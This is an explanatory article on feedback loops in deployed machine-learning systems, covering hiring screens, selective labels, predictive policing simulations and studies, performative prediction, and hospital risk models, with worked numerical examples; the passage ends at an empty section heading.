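# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems and the duty to assess them

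## What a feedback loop is and how it forms

A feedback loop occurs when an AI system's outputs change its own later inputs or training data. For example, one Fortune 500 company in the United States gets about 200 applications per opening, and its recruiters reject 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. The company learns whether an applicant would have got the job only if it interviews them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) ran a screening model over the company's archive of 88,666 applications, updating it along the way with the results of the applicants it selected if the company had actually interviewed them. Black or Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of those the recruiters chose to interview, compared with 4.2% of those the model chose.

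A tool like this learns only from the people it advanced. If it scores some kind of applicant too low, few of them get interviews, so few results come back that could correct the scores, and the scores stay low. Li and colleagues also tried a model that favoured applicants whose prospects it could estimate least precisely, to collect data on them, and the share rose to 24.3%. They estimated that the firm would have hired 27% of that model's picks, compared with 32% of the first model's and 10% of the recruiters'. The gap between 4.2% and 24.3% comes partly from the selection rule itself and partly from what each model went on to learn, and the two figures do not show how much each contributed.

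An output is whatever the system produces, such as a score, a label, a ranking or a paragraph of text. An input is the data it works from when it handles a case, here the résumé. Training data are the past examples from which a developer fits the model, and retraining means updating the model, continuously or at intervals, on data gathered since the last training run. Engineers use the word drift for any change over time in the data a system receives, whatever the cause. In a feedback loop, the system's own outputs cause the drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of an ageing population, which causes drift from outside the system. A hospital's model may well be affected by both at once.

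### The links of the loop

For the hiring tool, one pass round the loop runs like this:

1. Prediction. The model takes the résumé and computes a probability that the firm would hire this person, say 0.3.
2. Decision. A rule turns the number into an action, such as an interview for everyone above 0.5. A recruiter may apply the rule or overrule it.
3. Effect on the world. The applicant comes in for an interview, or looks for work elsewhere.
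4. Record. The firm notes who received and accepted an offer. For the people it rejected at the résumé stage it has nothing to note.
5. New data. Each recorded result joins its résumé in the data set.
6. Updated model. The developer retrains, and the next applicant's score comes from a model that the earlier scores helped to shape.

Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. If every new case enters the data set regardless of what the system decided about it, and the decision does not otherwise affect what the system later receives, the model is only learning from more data. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe the retraining step in that case as an open-loop system with memory. A weather model that takes in new observations every night is close to this, since its forecasts do not affect the weather.

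A feedback loop can also form without retraining, because a model whose parameters never change can still affect its later inputs. For example, many recommender systems use how long a user looked at earlier items as an input, and that time depends on which items the system showed.

This route has taken a new form in language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, because many of them keep notes on past work and consult them later. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store each task with their answer and a score for it. In ordinary use nobody supplies the right answer, so the agent or a related model does the grading. Wrong answers then get scores that are too high, and the agent later relies on them as good examples. On BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database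 queries, an agent reached 52.4% accuracy without memory, 54.0% with self-graded notes, and 56.9% with a method that marked down the inflated scores. The self-graded notes therefore helped a little, but the inflated scores reduced the benefit.

A loop with better information can help much more. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the agent stored verdicts on the outcomes of its work, along with later corrections. With the language model Mistral Large, its success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of a baseline that retrieved information from a fixed collection. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because the tasks and models differ, but they fit the argument of Asadolahi and colleagues that a corrective signal is useful only if its errors are not correlated with the agent's own.

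### Where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part of the decision process the decision affects. They distinguish between a person's real characteristics (such as ability to repay a loan), the features a lender can observe (such as a credit score), and the outcome (repayment or default). A decision can affect any of these, as well as who appears before the system and the data from which the model learns.

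| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it and their speech disappears from the data |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The observable signs of those characteristics | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises |
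| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A lender learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent |
| Outcome | The result that the model was predicting | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

The hiring tool belongs in the fourth row. Sampling, individual and feature loops alter inputs, so they can run even if the model stays fixed. An outcome loop closes only if someone uses the altered outcome again, typically in retraining. The types also overlap. A single lending system can change borrowers' finances, their credit scores, their chance of default, the lender's data and the pool of people who apply. In what the paper calls adversarial loops, people deliberately respond to the rule, as when students drill for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college.

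The classification covers the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, most of them about fairness, and they expect that others may need finer divisions. It is mainly useful for showing that feedback loops are not all one kind of harm. In their simulations of a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups, a feature loop removed a bias. The system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As users clicked or failed to click, their recorded behaviour came to reflect their real interests, and the error fell to about zero.

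Other loops caused harm in the same simulated setting. In one, users who got no recommendation left the platform and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed, so one group shrank from 504 members to 89. In an outcome loop, an initially unbiased model ended up with predictions about 0.2 too high for one group and about 0.2 too low for the other. These are toy models whose starting conditions the researchers chose, so they show that a loop can reduce bias but not how often real loops do. Baumann, one of the paper's lead authors, writes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) that loops reinforce, amplify "or occasionally mitigate" bias.

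### Loop gain

The effect of a feedback loop depends on its loop gain, the factor by which one pass round the loop multiplies a deviation. Suppose a model overstates a group's risk by 5 percentage points and nothing else disturbs it. With a gain of 0.5, the error falls to 2.5 points after one pass and 1.25 after two. With a gain of 1.1, it grows to 5.5 points, then 6.05, and reaches about 13 after ten passes (5 × 1.1¹⁰). Engineers also use a gain of one as the threshold for the systems they build, and the stability condition in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is a combined gain of less than one. The error cannot grow forever, because a percentage cannot exceed 100. A loop that drives a system to an extreme unrelated to the true state of the world is called a runaway loop.

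Even with a gain below 1, errors accumulate when each round adds a new one. If every retraining adds 5 points of error and the gain is 0.5, the total approaches 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which is 10 points. In general, an error of *e* per round builds up to *e*/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the gain, so at a gain of 0.9 the total approaches 50 points.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved a bound of this form for a model that tags photographs. Some users post pictures that the model has tagged, and the developer later collects them from the internet as training data. Each round adds *m* pictures with human tags and *k* with the model's tags. If training never adds more than δ to the bias already in the data, the total bias stays below δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds follow. This is the sum above with a gain of *k*/(*m* + *k*), the model's share of the new tags. The bound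 is 2δ when the model supplies half the new tags and 10δ when it supplies nine-tenths. With no new human tags, there is no bound.

The size of δ depends on how the model assigns its tags. For example, in some pictures of female health workers, nothing shows whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds of the existing tags on such pictures are "nurse", a model that always picks the likelier tag will label every new one "nurse" and skew the data further toward "nurse". A model that tags a random two-thirds of them "nurse" leaves the proportion unchanged. Random tagging gets more individual pictures wrong, but the resulting data is far safer to retrain on.

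The gain of a real feedback loop usually changes as the loop runs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, had language models answer questions from a store of notes and add each answer to the store, from which nothing was ever removed. Such a store gets worse whenever new notes are false more often than existing ones. The models copied falsehoods more readily when more of the notes they saw were false, so the feedback strengthened as the store got worse. Of 220 runs that started with 90% false notes, all but 3.6% ended either mostly true or mostly false, so an average over the runs describes almost none of them. Replacing random retrieval with a ranking by similarity changed the proportion of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points, which means that the gain depends on the whole system and can't be determined from the model alone.

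Positive feedback reinforces a change, and negative feedback counteracts it. Neither term means that the result is good or bad. For example, a hospital model that flags patients at risk of readmission creates negative feedback when, as intended, staff follow up with those patients and so keep them out of hospital. Pagan and colleagues point out that some writers nevertheless call a loop "negative" because they think it is harmful.

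Positive feedback does not always run away. The loop with a gain of 0.5 is reinforcing, but it settles. A negative loop can be unstable. With a gain of −1.1, the 5-point error becomes −5.5, then 6.05, and the swings keep widening. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) contains proofs of where the data end up in both the positive and the negative mode, and experiments on two synthetic data sets. For practical purposes, Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system settles and whether the state it settles in is desirable. Several of their simulated recommenders settled into a stable but biased state.

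### Direct reuse and indirect influence

In direct reuse, the output itself is stored and enters the system again as input or training data. The photo tags are one example. Others are the agents' notes and machine translations that a developer collects from the web along with human ones. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers were worried enough about the translation case to start watermarking their translation model's output.

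In the hiring case, the training data contains no scores, only genuine interview results for people whom the scores selected. This is indirect influence, in which an output changes people, decisions or records, and those changes alter later inputs. It can occur alongside the reuse of outputs as training data. Taori and Hashimoto assume that automatic tags do not affect which photographs people take. If they did, indirect influence would add to the effect of reusing the tags.

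An older paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google, classifies loops differently. It calls a loop "direct" when a model influences the selection of its own training data. This includes the hiring tool, even though none of its outputs is reused. A loop is "hidden" when two systems influence each other through the world, as when the trading models of two investment firms each react to prices that the other has moved.

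Developers can search for reused outputs if they have kept logs or added a watermark. Indirect influence is harder to find because it leaves no reused output in the data. The hiring records contain no false or machine-made entries, and the tool's influence shows only in a comparison with the records the firm would have had if the tool had scored people differently.

EU law requires developers of high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs "influencing input for future operations" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. How many feedback loops the rule covers depends on whether the quoted words include indirect influence as well as direct reuse.

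## Loops that arise because the system decides what gets recorded

Selective observation occurs when an organisation records outcomes only for the cases its system's decisions picked out. A hiring tool's records, for example, have no outcomes for the applicants it turned away. A loop forms when the developer trains the next model on those records as if they covered everyone, and the new model then picks the next cases.

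Statisticians call outcomes selective labels when an earlier decision determines which of them get recorded. A label is the outcome a model is trained to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example. A court wants to know whether a defendant will miss the trial or commit another crime if released. It can find out only for defendants who are released, so earlier bail decisions determine whose behaviour can be used to train a risk score.

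Lending records have the same gap, because they don't show whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker, such as a lender, that accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, and calls it naive to update the model using only data from those people. The gap also affects fairness checks. A lender can calculate the share of each group it accepted without knowing any outcomes, but it would need outcomes for the people it refused to learn whether it refuses more good borrowers from one group than from another. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to compare only the accepted people.

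Gaps in the data are harder to see in policing than in lending. A bank knows which applicants it refused, but a police database has no entry for a crime that nobody noticed, so an unpatrolled district can appear to have no crime.

### An urn with two colours

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur from records of past crime, and commanders send patrols to the places it ranks highest. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this process to a model simple enough to solve exactly.

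Two districts, A and B, share one officer. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day a ball is drawn at random, the officer goes to the matching district, and the ball returns to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The assumptions are generous, because the officer finds crime at its true rate in both districts.

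Suppose first that the two districts have equal crime, so the right split is 50/50, but 80% of the balls are red. The officer goes to A on 80% of days, and on average 80% of the new balls are red too. The loop gain is 1, so on average the error stays the same size.

The share of red balls fluctuates by chance while the urn holds few balls, then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability curve from 0 to 1 whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with 20 red and 80 black, the final share of red will usually be within a few percentage points of 20%. An officer who chose between the two districts by tossing a coin each day would soon have found that their crime rates were the same.

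Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 52.4% of the patrols (11/21). With patrols split evenly, 52.4% of new records come from B. But once B gets 52.4% of the patrols, it supplies 54.8% of the new records, because it now has both more crime and more visits. The odds that a new record comes from B are always 1.1 times the odds that the officer goes there. If each retraining used only the newest batch of records, B's share would reach about 72% after ten rounds and 99% after fifty. The urn changes more slowly because it keeps its old balls, but B's share of the patrols still approaches 100% with probability 1.

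The mistake is to count crimes found instead of dividing them by the number of visits, which would have given the correct rates of 10% and 11%.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California, using the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Estimates of actual drug use implied that one district should get 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated runs, its share went to 100%. This happened even though old balls disappeared at a rate of 1% a day to imitate software that trains only on recent data.

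### Crimes that the public reports

Police databases also contain crimes that residents report, and these arrive from both districts wherever the officer happens to be. In the urn, each day's reports add balls of both colours. If *x* is A's long-run share of patrols, it solves

Δ*x*² − (Δ + *R*)*x* + *r* = 0,

where Δ is B's rate of discovered crime minus A's, *R* is the rate of reported crime in both districts together and *r* is the rate of reported crime in A, all multiplied by the weight that the model gives to that kind of record.

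With crime rates of 10% in district A and 11% in district B, and equal weights for the two kinds of record, B gets 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. With rates of 10% and 30%, B gets 82.3% when it should get 75%. Reports therefore prevent runaway feedback, but they leave an error that is larger when the districts differ more. Ensign and colleagues point out that a forecast would be most useful in cities with these larger differences.

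This result depends on residents of both districts being equally likely to report crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* shows that unequal reporting skews the forecasts even when a model uses only victims' reports. In its simulations of Bogotá, the model predicted fewer hot spots than actual crime warranted in districts where victims seldom went to the police. The study did not simulate patrols, so this bias comes from the data and would exist without any loop.

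### Correcting for who was observed

Ensign and colleagues correct this by drawing a second ball after the officer finds a crime, and adding the new ball only if the second one has the other colour. Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols. A crime found in A now has a 10% chance of entering the records, and a crime found in B has a 90% chance. If the districts have equal crime rates, the urn gains balls of each colour at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. If their crime rates differ, the urn gains balls in proportion to the true rates and settles on the right split.

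A police force could apply this filter without access to its software's inner workings. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulation on the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police forces. The algorithm, which comes from models of earthquake aftershocks, gives each area a constant background rate and raises the forecast after every recorded crime by an amount that fades exponentially. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the unfiltered forecasts swung widely and did not settle at the correct split. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around it. When the data included residents' reports, the researchers filtered only the crimes that officers had discovered, because the reports did not depend on where the patrols went.

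When patrols are split 90/10 between two areas with equal crime, the filter discards 82% of the crimes that officers find. The alternative is to keep every record and weight it by 1 divided by the probability of observing it. Survey statisticians have used this method, called inverse-probability weighting, since the 1950s. Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a variant of it.

For example, suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants and chooses at random within each of two groups:

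| | Steady income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a loan | 90% | 10% |
| Loans made | 900 | 100 |
| Defaults recorded | 45 | 20 |
| Weight of each record | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Estimated defaults if everyone had borrowed | 50 | 200 |

The raw records contain 65 defaults on 1,000 loans, or 6.5%. The weighted estimate is 250 defaults among 2,000 applicants, or 12.5%, which is what the lender would have seen on average if it had lent to everybody. This estimate is noisier, because each extra default in the second group adds ten to the estimated total.

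If another 500 applicants have no credit history and the lender refuses them all, their chance of a loan is zero. The weight would then be 1/0, and there are no records to apply it to. Because anywhere from none to all of these applicants might have defaulted, the default rate for all 2,500 applicants could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and more data of the same kind will not narrow the range.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only if every kind of case has some minimum chance of being observed and selection depends on nothing relevant outside the data. Otherwise, it obtains only a range. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls the assumption that every case has some chance "rarely reasonable" in this setting, because cases that people find easy to reject never enter the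 data. A fixed cut-off like the lender's gives everyone below it no chance of being observed, as does a rule that sends patrols only to the top-ranked areas for every area ranked lower. The urn avoids this problem because a lottery decides where the officer goes.

The other condition fails when people base their selections on information they did not record. If loan officers met the applicants with irregular incomes and chose the most reliable tenth, perhaps only 10 of those 100 borrowers would default. The weighted estimate would then be 7.5%, although the true rate would still be 12.5%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, and gives judges' pretrial release decisions as an example.

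### Simulations by the EU's rights agency

*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes two simulations of policing in invented cities. Some settings come from crime statistics and victim surveys in Germany, Austria and Spain. In both simulations, police record only a third of all crimes, and a patrol makes them five times as likely to detect a crime. The patrols move during a run, while true crime rates, reporting rates and the visibility of crime stay constant.

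In the first simulation, two districts had equal crime but started with 20% and 80% of the patrols. A simple rule that allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the split at 20/80 for the whole run. This matches the urn, in which an equal-crime city keeps its initial bias on average. FRA then replaced the rule with naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method that estimates each category's probability from how often the category and its features occur in past data. After about 40 weeks, all the patrols were in the second district.

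The naive Bayes model produced a runaway feedback loop even when the districts started out equal and had equal crime. In five of ten runs, one district ended up with all the patrols, and in the other five, the other district did. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. FRA attributes the loop to the model's tendency to amplify random variation in the records. Chance alone determined which district got the patrols, so an auditor who looked only at the final records could easily have mistaken the result for a real difference in crime.

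The technical annex to FRA's report states, more accurately than the main text, that loops also form without machine learning and that machine learning speeds them up. The main text states at one point that a loop can occur only with machine learning, but the report's own results contradict this. The simple proportional rule also produced a runaway loop when true crime differed between the districts and few or no residents reported it, as Ensign and colleagues had proved.

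Differences in how readily residents reported crime, or in how easily police could see it, could send patrols to the wrong district. If two districts had almost equal crime, the one with less could get most of the patrols if its residents reported crime more than twice as readily. With no reporting at all, patrols could concentrate where crime was easiest to see, even if less of it occurred there. The initial allocation of patrols mattered least of the factors tested.

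The second simulation had 25 areas and used a model like PredPol's. FRA calls it the earthquake policing model because nobody outside the company knew how closely the commercial product followed the published model. Each day the five areas with the highest forecasts got five times as many police as the others. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but five started with more recorded crime (50% more according to the main text, twice as much according to the annex). After a simulated year, the forecasts for those five had risen and the forecasts for the rest had fallen. The forecasts changed little during the second year.

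Even when FRA set the historical data equal to the true rates, the model still overestimated crime in the top areas after a year. The same happened on a larger map with 138 areas and car theft figures from Berlin. The allocation rule is enough to explain this. If an area has 25% more crime than its neighbours but gets five times the patrols, and records come only from patrols, it will produce 6.25 times as many records.

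FRA tested three remedies. The first, more reporting by the public, helped as long as reporting rates did not differ much between districts. The second was Ensign and colleagues' filter. The third was regularisation, a mathematical restriction that keeps a model's predictions away from extremes. It has to be strong enough to stop the loop but weak enough to keep the forecasts useful. Simple technical measures like this had "some success", while cleaning up the historical data on its own did not seem very effective.

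FRA acknowledges limits to these results. The simulated police followed the forecasts automatically, whereas real commanders can question them and weigh other information. The simulations also left out differences in how officers behave between neighbourhoods, which could strengthen the loop. FRA could not test commercial systems because their workings are secret and detailed crime data are scarce in the EU. It still considered the findings strong enough to ask legislators to make assessments mandatory before and after deployment.

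### Oakland and Los Angeles

Two American studies are often cited on opposite sides of this debate. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. They chose drug crime because a national health survey provides an estimate of drug use that does not depend on the police. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in the mostly non-white, low-income areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard than elsewhere.

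For each day of 2011, the researchers computed which parts of the city the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This result shows a model reproducing a bias already in its data. It involves no feedback, because the researchers assumed that the patrols did not change how much crime the police found.

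Lum and Isaac simulated feedback in a separate run by raising the number of crimes observed in the targeted places by 20% and feeding the higher counts back into the algorithm. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted places widened over time. They concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and critics also objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. She also argued that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, because extra crimes found in targeted places would raise the forecasts whatever the true pattern of drug use. That is correct, but it does not show whether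 patrols find 20% more crime. The study shows what the algorithm would do if they did. It contains no evidence about what officers did with a forecast, and The Markup (2021) points out that it used no predictions from a police force's actual system.

The Los Angeles study does provide evidence about officers. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Each day, patrol officers in a division received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to visit when they had time. The algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a police analyst drew it on the others, but the officers did not know which had drawn it. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims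 usually report themselves.

The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. The paper acknowledges that the trial had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and that it could not show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with.

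The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated from day to day in the same streets, so crimes recorded on algorithm days were later available to both the algorithm and the analyst. If the records had gradually become more skewed, both arms would have been affected, and comparing them might have shown no difference. The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm, for these crimes, did not noticeably change who got arrested in the short run. It does not contradict the Oakland simulation, which looked at a different kind of crime and at effects that build up over time.

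### Evidence since then

A simulation of Baltimore suggests that the analysts' methods may have feedback loops too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's published algorithm with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. They used real crime records from 2019 to simulate 300 days of patrols under eight combinations of police numbers, reporting rates and crime types. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, and two officers had a 75% chance. Each extra officer therefore added fewer detections than the one before, whereas discoveries in the urn rise in proportion to visits.

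Both methods produced feedback loops. On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse over a longer period. By the last day, a hot-spot method that used a full year of records was the most accurate in six settings. In some settings the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of such a loop depends on the local records, so a result from one city can't be assumed to hold in another.

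Semsar and colleagues note that few studies have tracked these biases in systems that police use, and no field trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. Even basic facts are often missing. When Gizmodo examined PredPol's predictions, it could not establish whether officers had spent their free time in the predicted areas or whether the predictions had led to any particular arrest.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), is the closest thing to a field test of the loop. It covers a large, unnamed American jurisdiction. In November 2019, the police there added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast. Officers began to receive new boxes, but the software kept computing the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had received with similar boxes that they never saw.

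Recorded serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the boxes that officers received, a fall of about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that crime had moved to the surrounding streets. Recorded traffic incidents rose, although the evidence for this is weak. Calls about gunshots roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes. Jabri had no data on where officers went, but takes the extra calls as a sign that they visited the boxes.

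PredPol used gunshot calls in its forecasts, so the increase in those calls reinforced the loop. It also used most of the serious crimes, which fell by several times as much. On balance, patrols in this jurisdiction probably reduced the recorded crime that would have sent them back to the same boxes, whereas Lum and Isaac had assumed an increase. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast. A patrol may prevent a burglary, but a traffic offence is often recorded only because a patrol was there.

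## Loops that arise because predictions change outcomes

In the urn model of policing, patrols change which crimes enter the records but not how many crimes occur. The patrols that Jabri studied probably prevented some crimes, so the forecasts changed the outcomes they were predicting. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it has this effect. Better record-keeping can't solve this problem. Even if a lender recorded every borrower's outcome without error, those outcomes would still depend on the interest rates its model led it to charge.

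### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Machine learning theory usually assumes that cases come from a fixed probability distribution, *D*. The developer chooses the model's parameters, written θ, to minimise the expected loss, where loss is a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Perdomo and colleagues replace *D* with *D*(θ), the distribution of cases that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. They call the expected loss under that distribution the performative risk:

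PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here *Z* is a case (a person's features and outcome) and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ alters both the predictions and the cases on which the developer scores them.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces itself, so that retraining on those data would return the same model. In symbols, a stable model θₛ satisfies

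θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ),

where "arg min" means the value of θ that gives the smallest result. A search for the optimum takes into account how each candidate model would change the data. Retraining compares the candidates only on the data that the current model has produced.

Suppose a trade journal forecasts the price of a good, and buyers who expect a high price stock up early, which raises the price. If the forecast is θ, the average price is 10 + 0.5θ. The journal uses each observed average as its next forecast.

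| Round | Forecast | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 |

The distance to 20 halves in every round, so the loop gain is 0.5. At 20 the forecast is right on average and retraining no longer changes it, but the price has doubled from 10. The forecast error shrinks in every round, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, so anyone monitoring accuracy would think the model was improving.

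Accuracy alone therefore can't reveal a loop. The final records show forecasts of 20 and prices that average 20, and they would look the same if the price were 20 whatever anyone forecast. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to change the forecast or see what happens without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift*, point out that Perdomo and colleagues never consider the case where no model is used, so their framework can't define the effect of deploying one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes models that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so no efficient test can tell the predictions and outcomes apart.

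### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The first quantity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The gap between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss has curvature of at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. Retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss.

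Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the loop gain. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The price example meets this condition because its ε is 0.5.

The condition also requires that small changes in the model have only small effects. Suppose instead that the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half, and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The performatively optimal prediction is one half, which is always wrong by one half. Perdomo and colleagues found similar counterexamples for each of their other assumptions, so the guarantee depends on all of them.

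A stable model need not be optimal. "Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ for one kind of case and 0.5 − μ − εθ for the other, while the model predicts 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time for the first kind of case, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but heads comes up 76.7% of the time. Its squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions push the outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. If the predictions were about people, a developer who minimised performative risk would be rewarded for making those people more predictable.

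Under further conditions on the loss, the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. This result covers only prediction error, so a model can be stable and nearly optimal and still make the outcome much worse for the people concerned.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. For example, a high-risk rating can raise a borrower's interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the rating looks correct in the records. A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely. For example, if a hospital acts on a readmission warning and follow-up care prevents the readmission, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

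In the price example, a forecast would be self-defeating if raising it lowered the average outcome. If the average outcome is 10 − 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast, forecasts that start at 0 go to 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and settle at about 6.7. With a steeper response, such as 10 − θ, they alternate between 0 and 10 and never settle. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating because drivers who hear of a jam take another road. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses traffic forecasts as one of its two main examples. The other is a job-centre model whose high-risk scores make people more likely to get a training place, which helps them find a job sooner if the training works.

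Institutions often want their predictions to be self-defeating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that they can spend more on helping those pupils. The effect depends on what people do with a score. A high predicted risk of death can bring a patient more intensive treatment, which makes the prediction less likely to come true, or a move to palliative care, which makes it more likely.

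Retraining creates a different problem in each case. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the self-fulfilling case with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. In its hypothetical hospital, doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO technology improves, the hospital will have no data showing that these patients could now survive.

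One example of a self-defeating prediction is a warning that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop. In the new data, patients who seemed to be in danger did well, so the model appears to have overestimated their risk. If the hospital retrains the model without accounting for the treatment, the next version may give similar patients a lower score, and they may not get the treatment that kept the earlier patients safe.

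### Simulated retraining in hospitals

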